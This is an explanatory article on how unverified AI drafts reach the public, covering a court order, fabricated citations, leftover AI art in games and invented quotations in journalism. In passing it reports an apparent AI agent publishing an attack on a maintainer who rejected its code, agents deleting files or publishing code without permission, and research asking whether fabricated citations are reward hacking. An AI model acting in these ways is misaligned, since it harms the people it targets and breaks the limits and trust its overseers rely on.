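# How unreviewed AI drafts end up in finished products

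## What a provisional draft is and what should stop it

According to a letter from Senator Grassley (2025), Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order on July 20, 2025 that named people who were not parties to the case and referred to declarations from four people who do not appear in the case. Wingate (2025) explained three months later that a law clerk had drafted the order with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that the court had posted an early version that had not gone through the usual review.

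People use generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, for a lot of temporary work. A game artist generates a poster to fill a wall until the real one is ready, a researcher asks for a list of references to look up later, and a programmer has a model write trial code. Somebody usually replaces or corrects this material, but sometimes it reaches the public as if it were finished. This has happened in games, journalism, courts, official reports, research and software.

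### Drafts, checks and escapes

A provisional draft is AI output, in any form, that its user meant to replace or that nobody had yet verified. Temporary art is a draft even if it contains no errors, because its maker meant to take it out. A reference list intended for the final paper is also a draft until somebody has opened the sources.

Release is the step that puts work before its audience, such as shipping a game, publishing an article, filing a brief, issuing an order, or deploying code. A check is any step before release at which a person or program could stop a draft. The judge is the main check in a judge's chambers. Former federal judge Shira Scheindlin said in the ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* that most judges ask their law clerks for first drafts of opinions. She said that in her chambers she then went over each draft carefully and often edited it heavily. An escape is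 a provisional draft that gets past every check and is released.

News coverage often groups other cases with escapes. A studio that picks AI art for its finished game, and reviews it as it would any other art, has made a choice that players may dislike, but no unreviewed draft has escaped. A website that knowingly posts machine-written articles nobody has read is a harder case. Those articles technically meet the definition because they are unverified. But the owner meant to publish them as they were and set up no check, so the fault lies in the policy.

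Invented authors are also a different problem. Someone makes up a journalist, generates an article and sells it to an editor. The editor's checks fail, but against a person working to defeat them. When an AI agent, a model that runs commands and uses tools by itself, deletes files or publishes code without anyone's permission, the failure is in access control. In an escape, the people in charge release the material themselves, directly or through their ordinary procedure, and it is not what they thought it was.

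### Why models invent references, and why the drafts look finished

A fabricated reference is a citation of a case, paper or other source that does not exist. Researchers have studied this fault closely, partly because they can usually look up whether a source is real.

The standard explanation for why language models produce false statements begins with pretraining, when a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed that this stage produces false statements even if the text contains no errors. They use the model as a classifier that counts a plausible statement as valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier misclassifies valid statements or errors. The classifier does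 well on spelling because spelling follows patterns, so the model seldom misspells. But a model can only learn a stranger's birthday by memorizing it, since there is no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to invent at least 20% of birthdays.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune a model for these benchmarks also train it to guess.

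References fit this account less well than birthdays do. A published paper usually appears in more than one bibliography, and in the earlier version of the theory, Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for pretraining to make models invent facts that recur, including publications. Models probably still invent references partly because many papers do not recur much. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to name 100 papers on twenty computer-science topics without a search tool, then looked up each one. Fifteen records were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had wrong details, and 17 matched nothing. Accuracy rose with the number of citations a paper had received, and above about 1,200 citations the model reproduced records nearly word for word. Titles and first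 authors took the least repetition to get right, journals and page numbers took far more, and publication years hardly improved.

An invented reference can mix real and made-up details. When Niimi asked for papers on a marketing technique, GPT-4.1 returned one with authors, title, journal, volume and pages in the proper order. Some of the authors' names came from one real paper, the start of the title came from another, and the journal was real, but the rest was made up. Niimi's sample was small, a hundred records from one model, but *GhostCite* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The share of invented references in that study rose from about 28% among those dated 2000 to almost 99% among those dated 2025, and recent papers have had the least time to be mentioned in training text.

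Asking for references can also put false ones in a draft. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) put questions to ten commercial models with and without a request for references. No model gave a formal citation without the request. With it, between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references, depending on the model, had no match in three scholarly databases. These figures slightly overcount false references, since a web search for 75 of the unmatched ones found eight that exist.

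Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment on models with downloadable weights, changing only the prompt. Among models that had gone through post-training (the tuning that follows pretraining), asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation from 34% to 74%. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward in post-training causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that merely follows instructions would also supply citations when asked. The study did not test any frontier models.

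Newer models do not necessarily help. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer models from three families without internet access. The newer ones cited so much more that the number of fake references per answer rose in every pair, even where the share of references that were fake did not. The paper conjectures that developers now train models with search tools, and that the models keep citing when the tools are missing. Models make a similar error in code when they name software packages that do not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), such packages made up 3.6% to 5.0% of all package mentions by five recent models, and the best of them did about as well as the best model of 2024.

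A generated text can be faultless in spelling and layout even where its content is made up. The theory of Kalai and colleagues suggests that this happens because spelling and layout follow patterns, which models learn well, while many particular facts do not. Human drafts tend to look unfinished. A sketch has pencil lines, and a level designer marks the spot for a statue with a gray box. The box is a placeholder, a temporary asset used until the final one is made, and it is hard to mistake for the final statue. An image generator asked for the same placeholder returns a fully rendered statue, which can look finished.

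Naser describes invented references as correctly formatted and nearly indistinguishable from real ones unless someone looks them up. Faulty code can be just as hard to spot. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on coding requests that involve impossible tasks or nonexistent components, and 21% of the hallucinations were programs that run but don't do what is claimed. Running the program, the most natural quick test, would not expose them.

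### Four ways a draft escapes

If a draft's appearance will not stop it, something else has to. There are four ways for that to go wrong.

1. Nobody marked it as a draft. Nothing in the file, its name or its attached data records that it is temporary, and the next person to handle it takes it for final work.
2. Somebody skipped a check. The reviewer or the program was available, and the work went out without passing through.
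3. A check missed it. A reviewer looked at the draft, or a program scanned it, and passed it.
4. Somebody released the wrong version. A final version existed or was on its way, and an earlier file went out in its place.

One escape can have several of these causes. The Mississippi order was the wrong version of the document, and Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, reported the same of an opinion his court posted on June 30, 2025. Both cases also involved skipped review. The causes still need separating because they have different remedies. Wingate's chambers now require a second law clerk to review every draft independently. That will catch errors in the drafts the clerk sees, but it protects the public only if the file that reaches the docket is the one the clerk reviewed.

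### The arithmetic of several checks

Organizations seldom rely on a single check. They hope that what one reviewer misses another will catch, and a short formula shows how much that hope depends on the reviewers working separately. Suppose check i misses a share mᵢ of the bad items that reach it. Suppose also that the checks are independent, meaning that a bad item which got past one check is no more likely than any other bad item to get past the next. With k checks, the share of bad items that escapes is

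m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

If three reviewers work independently and each misses 20% of fabricated references, then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 out of 1,000, get through. Suppose instead that the second and third reviewers see the first one's approval and trust it. They pass everything they receive, so m₂ and m₃ are both 1, and 200 out of 1,000 get through even though the organization chart still shows three checks.

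The four ways of escaping fit into the same formula. A skipped check has a miss rate of 1, as does a program that blocks marked files if nobody marked the file. Releasing the wrong version can set every mᵢ to 1 at once. Even a check that somebody carries out may miss far more than 20%. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that moderators at the preprint server arXiv, who do not set out to audit reference lists, let through 78.8% of nonexistent references. The formula gives only the share of errors that get through, so if models start to produce twice as many fake references per answer, the same checks will let through twice as many.

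Independence is a strong assumption, even for reviewers who never speak to each other, because a fault that is hard for one person to see is often hard for the next. The general formula therefore defines m₂ as the share of items missed by the first check that the second also misses, and so on for later checks. If that share is 60% for both later reviewers, the three checks let through 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.2%, nine times the figure for independent checks.

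Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check a child's medicine. Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses. The nurses nearly always made the second check, but in most cases the first nurse had primed the second, and these primed checks reduced errors no more than a single nurse's check. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In a randomized simulation trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), independent double-checking helped experienced nurses find errors but did not help nurses early in their careers.

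AI tools that check one another raise the same issue. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), gives the number of effective votes, where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine models provide 2.18 effective votes. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

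Judging sentence pairs is very different from looking for fake references, though, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) provides a counterexample from a more similar task. It planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones different AI reviewers caught. On errors in citations and numbers, two of the strongest systems agreed hardly more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement), so running both would catch many errors that either alone would miss. AI checks can apparently be close to independent, but someone has to measure the overlap for the particular tools and kind of error.

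### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody keeps a complete record of escapes. The evidence comes from incident reports, court databases, large audits and experiments, which are useful for different purposes.

Incident reports have the most detail about how a draft got out. By 2026 the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers who submit mostly news articles, held 1,460 incidents. An OECD monitor that uses language models to sort news stories held 9,218. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives these counts and describes six filters between an event and such a list. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize AI as the cause, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. The pass rates multiply, so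 if half of the remaining events got through each filter, fewer than 2% of all events would end up in the list.

The Mississippi order was almost not recorded as an AI incident. In August 2025 Wingate attributed the mistakes to "clerical errors" and declined to say more (ABA Journal, *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*). He described the clerk's use of AI in October, after a senator had asked. People who use AI at work against the rules have a reason to hide it, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns that such use may be common but rarely reported. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that the AI Incident Database also draws almost exclusively on English-language media, which favor surprising or controversial stories. Because incident lists contain only the cases that somebody noticed, they can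 show that a kind of failure happens, and often how, but not how frequently. A rising count may mean only that more people use AI or that more reporters are looking.

Court databases have a firmer rule for inclusion. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, along with a few where AI use remained unconfirmed. It contained 1,455 decisions by May 17, 2026. A judge has considered the matter in each one, which isn't true of most incidents reported in the news. The database still leaves out any fake citation that neither the opponent nor the judge looked up.

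Audits can count errors that reached publication without anyone noticing. Zhao and colleagues compared 111 million references in 2.5 million papers with bibliographic databases. Some genuine references always fail to match because of garbled titles or obscure sources, so the team used the failure rate from before chatbots became widespread as a baseline and counted only the excess. This gave an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four collections of papers. Because the estimate describes the references as a whole, it cannot establish that a particular one is fake or how it got past the people who read the paper. The method also needs an index to compare against, and none exists for temporary art or for a remark that a chatbot left in an article.

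Experiments can isolate causes, as Naboulsi's did by changing only the prompt. Researchers can also plant known errors in a document and count how many a reviewer finds, which measures mᵢ directly. But reviewers in an experiment often know they are being tested, so their miss rates at work may well be higher.

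## Temporary AI art left in finished games

The evidence about leftover placeholders in video games comes from cases that players happened to notice. In the best-known ones, *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, *Crimson Desert* and *1666: Amsterdam*, the studio admitted that the art was AI-generated but said it was made early in development and left in by mistake. Many critics don't believe this explanation. Knowing how studios normally add and remove temporary art helps in judging it.

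### The path into a release build

A studio needs its game to run long before the artists finish their work, because designers have to walk through a level to see whether it works. The studio regularly assembles a build, a playable version made from the current code and assets, with placeholders for unfinished art.

Developers often use AI placeholders to do more than fill a gap. Pearl Abyss, the Korean studio behind *Crimson Desert*, wrote that AI images helped it explore tone and atmosphere early in production, in a statement quoted in full in PCGamesN's *Pearl Abyss confirms Crimson Desert "unintentionally included" AI-generated assets*. Patrice Désilets, who leads the small team making *1666: Amsterdam*, wanted variety. According to GamesRadar+'s *With gen AI assets cut from Assassin's Creed creator's new game demo*, he told journalists that AI could give him 75 variations of one thing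 and that no group of illustrators could do that in three seconds. A gray box wouldn't work for either purpose, because the team wants to see roughly what the finished scene will look like.

A designer then places the image in a level. The level usually stores only a reference to the image file, and the engine, the software that runs the game, loads whatever the file contains, whether the painting is temporary or final. To replace a temporary painting, an artist has to overwrite the file, or somebody has to point the level to a different file.

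Somebody should also record that a replacement is due, for example in the studio's task tracker or in the file name. But the game runs the same if nobody does, and keeping these records is a chore on a project with tens of thousands of files. When a reader of Techdirt's *Hey, Game Devs* suggested putting every placeholder into one folder and deleting it near the end of development, another replied that moving files out of their usual place makes a mess of the whole project.

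Staff and testers play the builds, often for years, and can catch an unlisted placeholder if it looks wrong. A tester will report a gray box but has no reason to report a statue that looks finished. Josh Sawyer, of the studio Obsidian, therefore wants placeholders to look absurdly temporary. "If you use a temp asset that seems passable, it may stay there," he wrote in a post that appears in Aftermath's *Crimson Desert Caught Using AI Images, Resulting Apology Written For Suckers*.

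At the end of development, a program collects the files that the levels refer to and packs them into the release build. It normally reports missing files, but it packs a temporary AI painting with everything else unless the studio has set up a build check that rejects files marked as temporary.

A studio can thus catch an ordinary placeholder from its list or by how it looks. For an AI image that looks finished, the studio has only the list. If nobody listed the image, somebody has to remember where it came from, possibly for years. Sandfall Interactive, the French studio that made *Clair Obscur*, dates its AI experiments to 2022 in a statement that GosuGamers quotes, and the game came out in April 2025. Désilets said his team had used AI two or three years before releasing the results.

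### Three games with leftover art

heise online's *Clair Obscur* reports that players found a billboard covered in gibberish within days of the launch of the role-playing game *Clair Obscur*. Its developer, Sandfall, replaced the billboard's texture, the image covering its surface, in a patch released by April 29, 2025. The patch notes, reproduced in Maxroll's *Hotfix 1.2.2 is Live for Expedition 33* (2025), list the change among several bug fixes. They call the old image "a placeholder texture" and do not mention AI.

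Sandfall talked about AI only later. PC Gamer's *Indie Game Awards pulls two awards from Clair Obscur over generative AI* reports that in a June interview with the newspaper El País, cofounder François Meurisse said the studio had used "some AI, but not much". The studio then explained that a few people had briefly tried AI tools to make temporary textures. It said that it had always intended to replace them before release, that quality assurance had missed the mistake, and that it had fixed it within five days. The game's director, Guillaume Broche, gave much the same account at the end of the year in GamesRadar+'s *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33 director admits Sandfall "tried" AI*. He said the team disliked the tools and removed the AI texture as soon as it found it.

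On December 18, 2025, the Indie Game Awards named *Clair Obscur* Game of the Year and best debut. Three days later, they withdrew both prizes and gave Game of the Year to *Blue Prince* and best debut to *Sorry We're Closed*. The awards exclude games made with generative AI. According to the organizers' statement, quoted by GamesRadar+, a representative of Sandfall, the game's studio, had agreed that the studio used no generative AI in development, but the studio confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had used it.

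The organizers acknowledged that Sandfall had already patched the texture out, but this made no difference because the rule covered how a studio makes its game. Sandfall would have broken it even if a tester had caught the billboard before release. heise online saw no sign that anyone verifies what developers declare to the awards, and in this case players had found the billboard eight months earlier.

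The open-world fantasy game *Crimson Desert* also contained temporary AI art. Engadget's *Crimson Desert developer apologizes and promises to replace AI-generated art* (2026) reports that players were posting suspected AI art a day after the game came out in March 2026. One painting in a building called Oakenshield Manor shows knights on two-legged horses, several of which merge with their riders. Kotaku (2026) also describes smudged faces and repeated antisemitic caricatures. The developer, Pearl Abyss, apologized on March 22. It wrote that it had always intended to replace such images after final work and review by its art and development teams, and that some had been left in the release unintentionally.

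Pearl Abyss also promised to audit every asset in the game. This suggests that it had no complete list of its AI images or didn't trust the one it had, since it could otherwise have checked only the images on the list. The replacements began to arrive about a week after launch. As Yardbarker's *Crimson Desert Patch 1.01 Removes AI Art, Adds New Mounts* points out, the patch notes describe them as an adjustment to the game's art direction and don't mention AI. Yardbarker calls them a first wave, whereas Push Square (2026) reported that the studio had removed all AI assets from the game.

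Push Square expects more such cases because, it says, AI placeholders have become common and strict deadlines let them slip through the final quality checks. This is plausible, but the outlet is giving its impression and cites no figures.

The third studio, Panache Digital Games, gave the most informative account. In June 2026 it released a free prologue to *1666: Amsterdam* on the online store Steam, and players soon complained about AI-generated art. On June 9, Panache said it had gone through the assets with its artists and found "early versions" of some in-game portraits and marketing images (quoted in Walker 2026, *1666*). It promised to replace them with human-made versions and to keep AI assets out of the full game.

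In August, Désilets said the portraits got through because the team had grown so used to seeing them that "we didn't even realize it was AI anymore". If he is right, years of playing the builds made the team worse at catching these images, while players who had never seen them picked them out quickly. This is one person's recollection, given at an event to promote the game, but Désilets had little reason to make it up because it is more embarrassing than the June statement.

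He also said that the team hadn't retouched some of the images enough "in the pipeline", which fits less well with the idea of a placeholder, since studios discard placeholders rather than retouch them. Panache may have planned to paint over at least some of the AI art and ship the result. The images would still be unfinished drafts, but the promise of human-made versions would then be a change of plan, made after players objected. By August, according to Désilets, all the paintings were "real ones".

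### AI material that nobody called temporary

Three other companies that players caught with AI material in 2026 did not, at least in news reports, call it a placeholder. Hotta's August 12 update to *Neverness to Everness* in China contained a picture of a seahorse with the watermark of Doubao, an AI assistant made by ByteDance. *Neverness To Everness Devs Forget To Remove Watermark For Free Trial* (Parker, 2026) reports that players on the video site Bilibili noticed it. It was the game's third AI controversy that year. Hotta had earlier admitted using AI tools for a small number of background and environmental assets, and it never promised to stop.

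Hotta therefore probably meant to publish an AI picture, but without the watermark. The case is still somewhat relevant to placeholders, because the studio released the picture even though a watermark is about as plain a label as an image can have. Presumably nobody there looked at the picture closely or had the job of stopping the release.

In the other two cases, the people who answered to the public said they hadn't known about the AI. On November 21, a Reddit user reported that music in a new challenge in *The Binding of Isaac: Repentance+* contained metadata from Suno, an AI music generator. Edmund McMillen, who created *The Binding of Isaac*, wrote the same day that he "had no idea". Nicalis, which releases the game's updates, removed the tracks from the PC version within hours and submitted corrected console versions. When Stewart (2026) reported on the case the next day in *No, AI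 Music Isn't Staying in Binding of Isaac Repentance+; Removed*, Nicalis had not explained how the music got in.

Unknown Worlds, the studio behind *Subnautica 2*, had assured players it did not use generative AI. On December 1 it replaced an advertisement for a new update and confirmed that AI had added the word "update" to the image. The studio said it had been unaware of this and promised strict measures, according to GamesRadar+'s *Subnautica 2 Tar Trek ad sparks backlash over AI*.

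A replacement list would not have helped McMillen or Unknown Worlds, because nobody had told them there was anything to put on it. Neither company has disclosed the facts needed to decide whether the music and the lettering count as escapes, especially whether the people who made them considered them final.

Players also sometimes mistake bugs for AI art. In September 2026, they suspected that a strange-looking bathroom sign in *Marvel's Wolverine* was AI-generated. James Stevenson, community and marketing director at the studio Insomniac Games, answered that the sign came from a "UV map bug" and that the game had no AI-generated assets, as GamingBolt's *Marvel's Wolverine Doesn't Have AI-Generated Assets, Insomniac Clarifies* reports. A UV map sets which part of a flat image goes on which part of a 3D object. If the map is wrong, a sign that a human artist drew correctly can look stretched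 or scrambled, much like the lettering that older image generators produced.

Stevenson's denial also rests on the studio's word, but players can partly test it. If it is true, the same artwork should appear in the right places once Insomniac corrects the map, whereas Sandfall and Pearl Abyss had to bring in different pictures. The suspicion had some basis, since GamingBolt notes that PlayStation, the game's publisher, uses AI for placeholder art and voices. But an odd picture alone is weak evidence, much weaker than a watermark or Suno's metadata. Game developers had already complained that people make such accusations with no evidence, as Foley (2026) reported in June in *"AI slop" has become a harmful insult hurled around with no evidence*.

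Players must also miss some AI art. They spotted the paintings in *Crimson Desert* because of bizarre errors, such as a two-legged horse, which reminded PCGamesN of early AI image generation. Current generators make fewer such errors, so players may not notice a placeholder that a studio generated this year and left in. A future drop in reports would therefore not necessarily mean that studios had become more careful.

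### Explanation or excuse

Techdirt calls the placeholder explanation "sloppy at best, and a lie of an excuse at worst". These are separate charges, because a studio can be telling the truth that the art was a placeholder and still have been careless to leave it in the game.

Critics have decent grounds for suspecting that studios are lying when they call the art an oversight, since that is easier to admit than hoping nobody would notice. Both Sandfall and Pearl Abyss replaced the art without mentioning AI in their patch notes, and Pearl Abyss added an AI disclosure to its Steam page only after players had found the paintings. Walker thinks studios are testing what they can get away with, given how many games have "accidentally" included AI art. Luke Plunkett, in Aftermath, asks what else a game as large as *Crimson Desert* might contain that players haven't found. The A.V. Club observed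 about Sandfall that the public has little to rely on except developers' word and players' scrutiny.

Plunkett also argues, less convincingly, that the explanation makes little sense because generating an image is more work than using a normal placeholder. A Techdirt reader gave the example of a designer who has to judge whether a horror level is scary enough, which is hard when the monster is a bright green block. Pearl Abyss described a similar purpose when it wrote about tone and atmosphere. Studios also left temporary material in games long before they had AI. Another reader, who started at BioWare about 25 years ago, remembered colleagues finding an obscene joke in one of its text files. Both accounts are comments under an article, and one is anonymous, but they describe ordinary situations.

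Plunkett quotes Sawyer's warning about passable placeholders to show that Pearl Abyss should have known better. But the warning also makes it easier to believe that the studio meant to replace its AI paintings. If passable temporary art tends to stay in a game, a team that intends to replace it will sometimes fail to.

Quick removal is weak evidence that the art was temporary, since Nicalis and Unknown Worlds acted fast without ever calling theirs temporary. Stronger evidence would be that the final art, or at least a task to make it, existed before players complained. Ubisoft came closest to showing this in November 2025, when players objected to a loading screen of a Roman banquet in its strategy game *Anno 117: Pax Romana*. In a statement that Kotaku reproduced, the company said that a placeholder had slipped through its review process, and it published the final image with the statement.

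Even this is not conclusive, because PC Gamer described the new image as a touched-up version of the placeholder, and an artist could have made it after the complaints began. PC Gamer also pointed to another suspect illustration, with a headless senator, that Ubisoft's explanation did not cover. But a reviewer for Aftermath had thought the other loading screens looked like raw, unfinished sketches, as one would expect if the artists had run out of time.

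The explanation is most credible for *Clair Obscur*. Sandfall called the texture a placeholder in the first week, long before any award depended on it, and deliberately leaving a gibberish billboard in the game would have saved the studio almost nothing. *Crimson Desert* had more paintings to replace, so leaving them in could have saved more. Pearl Abyss may well have intended to replace them, but it has not said whether anyone was assigned to do it. For *1666: Amsterdam*, the explanation is probably half true, given what Désilets said about retouching. The studios could settle much of this themselves, because version-control software normally records when each file in a project changed, which could show when work on the final art began.

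The charge of sloppiness is much harder to answer, and the studios hardly try. Sandfall, Pearl Abyss, Ubisoft and Panache all conceded that their own process had let the art through. Techdirt does not object to every use of AI in games, but it finds it inexcusable for a studio to use AI placeholders without a process for removing them. The reader who defended realistic placeholders agreed, saying that developers have legitimate uses for them but should also tag every AI image automatically and get regular alerts about any that remain in the latest build.

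## Chatbot remarks and invented quotations in published journalism

An editor is supposed to read a news story before it is published, but AI drafts have still reached readers in three ways. Someone pastes in a reply without deleting the chatbot's remarks around the text, a reporter mistakes an AI summary for a person's own words, or a newspaper prints material it has bought and assumes that the seller edited it.

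### Replies pasted with the chatbot's remarks

A chatbot's reply usually contains more than the text its user wanted. It may start with a note about the changes and end with an offer of another version, and anyone who copies the whole reply into an article has to delete both.

On November 12, 2025, Dawn, Pakistan's leading English-language newspaper, printed a business story about car sales that ended with a chatbot's offer to write "an even snappier 'front-page style' version". Readers of the print edition noticed, according to Mothership's *Pakistan news outlet admits to using AI to edit article* (2025). Dawn deleted the paragraph from its website. In *Regret* (2025), a notice in the next day's paper, the editor admitted that someone had edited the story with AI against the paper's policy and said that an investigation was under way.

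Three British and Australian outlets left chatbot remarks in published articles in 2026, according to Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of AI mishaps at the trade magazine Press Gazette. A Telegraph article about Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping contained, halfway down, a paragraph that introduced "two additional subheads" to maintain an "authoritative, broadsheet pace". The Telegraph removed the paragraph shortly after publishing the article on May 13 and declined to comment.

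In July, a Marie Claire Australia article about the new film of *The Odyssey* included a remark that "embracing his villain era" sounded more natural than another phrase. A day later, its publisher, Are Media, told the news site Crikey that the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, which company policy allows. The article has since been taken down. Tobitt does not say who first noticed the remarks in the Telegraph and Marie Claire Australia.

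Bristol Live left a chatbot's remark at the end of a Facebook post the same month. The chatbot had received a text with no instructions and had rewritten it in a "punchy, scannable format based on our previous tasks". Somebody had apparently pasted in stories so often that they had stopped typing a request. Facebook users pointed out the remark in the comments, and Bristol Live deleted it.

KGTV's *Fact or Fiction* and Are Media both mistakenly call the leftover text a prompt, which is what the user types. These outlets all published part of the chatbot's reply, so the paragraphs around the remark probably came from the chatbot too.

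A careful reader would have caught all of these remarks, since nobody expects a story about car sales to end with an offer to rewrite it. So nobody can have read the final text closely, although an editor may well have read an earlier version. If someone runs a story through a chatbot after the last human reading, nobody checks what the chatbot changed. The Telegraph's subheads may be an example of this, because editors tend to add subheads late.

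The remark itself does little damage. A more serious risk is that a chatbot asked to tighten a story can also alter a figure or a quotation, and people who miss a paragraph addressed to the editor are unlikely to catch a changed digit. Dawn didn't mention any wrong figures in its notice, and the remark doesn't prove there were any.

### How a summary gains quotation marks

Quotation marks mean that a person used exactly these words. A summary changes the words, which is harmless as long as everyone who handles it knows it is a summary. But if someone working on an article mistakes an AI tool's summary for the person's exact words, the summary may be published as a quotation.

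The best-documented example is a story about Scott Shambaugh that Ars Technica, a technology news site, published on February 13, 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain a popular plotting library for the programming language Python. He had rejected code from an apparent AI agent, which then seems to have published an attack on him. The story misquoted Shambaugh, and Benj Edwards, one of its two reporters, later explained in a statement how that happened. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* and Tobitt both quote from the statement.

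Edwards had a fever and was adding material from Shambaugh's blog to an existing draft. He first tried an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, for extracting passages word for word. It would not process the post, which described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. A paraphrase from that exchange went into his outline notes as if it were Shambaugh's own text. He then moved the quotations from his notes into the article without checking them against the blog.

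The error became hard to see once it was in the notes. Edwards had set out to collect verbatim passages, so he had some reason to believe that his notes contained only those, and he could not have told from reading a ChatGPT sentence that it wasn't verbatim.

The published story quotes Shambaugh as warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that this sentence doesn't appear in his blog. Shambaugh added a note to the blog saying he hadn't written the quotations or talked to Ars Technica, and Edwards asked the site to pull the story.

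Ars Technica took the article down after 102 minutes, according to the retraction notice that MediaPost reproduces. TheWrap dates the removal to two days later, but that is when the site's *Editor's Note* (2026) appeared. The site reviewed recent work, found no other cases and fired Edwards. It also barred staff from using AI to generate, extract or summarize anything they attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase.

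At the New York Times, the AI tool itself presented a summary as a quotation. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* reports the explanation the newspaper gave Cyca (2026). The Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, had used AI to find the latest public remarks by Pierre Poilievre, who leads Canada's Conservative Party. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed passages from it, but the passage she used was the tool's summary.

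The article, published online on April 14, 2026, quoted Poilievre as telling "turncoats" who had left his party to resign that night and run in by-elections, and dated the remark to a speech in March. The Times later replaced the quotation with a passage from an April speech, in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to throw out a member who switches parties. He did not speak of turncoats in that speech, according to the editors' note that Willison (2026) reproduces. The false quotation turned a proposal for removing such members into a demand that they resign.

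The day after publication, a reader named Iris posted on the social network Bluesky to ask about the quotation. She had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find it there. Pixel Envy notes in *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* that the Times had also printed the quotation on page A7. The Times corrected the online article only on May 1, after 17 days. A spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter was not a regular Bluesky user.

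On May 12 the Times emailed its freelancers a reminder not to submit AI-generated material. Pugliese reproduces the email in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. The email could hardly have been a remedy for the Stevis-Gridneff case, because Stevis-Gridneff was on staff. *Erroneous AI* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review column, reports that the Times denied any connection between the email and the case.

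In May 2026, a story in the Danish newspaper Berlingske about an economic council's report on drinking water included experts and quotations that an AI tool had invented. According to Tobitt, a journalist used the tool to summarize what experts had said in an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received that article.

A journalist at another Danish paper, Information, could not find two of the three researchers in the story, and the third had never spoken to Berlingske, according to Aarli-Grøndalen's *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater* (2026). Greger's *Berlingske-journalist får komme tilbake på jobb* (2026) reports that the two did not exist. The story stood for less than four weeks, since Berlingske had sent home the reporter who wrote it by May 27. The paper removed seven paragraphs and corrected two quotations. An outside consultant then checked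 the reporter's other articles since January and found small errors in four, none of them connected with AI. The reporter was cleared to return in late June, according to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026).

A third Danish paper, Politiken, made a similar mistake in May 2025 in a fact box about an author. Politiken has a tool that writes fact boxes from the paper's archive, but somebody used an open AI tool instead, and the box contained false claims about the author's prizes and books. In both newsrooms, the tool didn't have the text it was supposed to draw on, and evidently nothing in the output showed that the text was missing.

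Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Gemini to summarize reports for his newsletter about journalism. He seems to have turned the summaries into quotations himself, and later admitted that he had put words into people's mouths and should have presented them as paraphrases. The freelancer Menno van den Bos contacted the Columbia Journalism Review about a newsletter post on one of its special issues, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). He eventually found quotations he could not verify in 15 of 53 posts, and NRC published the findings.

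Late in 2025, Vandermeersch noticed false quotations in two articles but did not correct them, so they remained in the articles for months. His employer, the publisher Mediahuis, suspended him, as Desmarais reports in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (2026).

AI drafts can also include another writer's words without quotation marks. Alex Preston, a freelance critic, used AI on a draft book review for the New York Times, and the tool added material from the Guardian's review of the same book. Preston didn't recognize it as another writer's work. The Times published the review in January 2026 and learned of the overlap from a reader.

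### What the editor sees

Editors usually doubt a quotation because it seems out of character or doesn't fit the rest of the story. A summary of someone's views presented as a quotation will often pass both tests, because it resembles what the person thinks. It may even read better than the original. Cyca calls Poilievre's real words "considerably less swashbuckling" than the invented ones, and an editor looking for a lively quotation would probably have preferred the false one.

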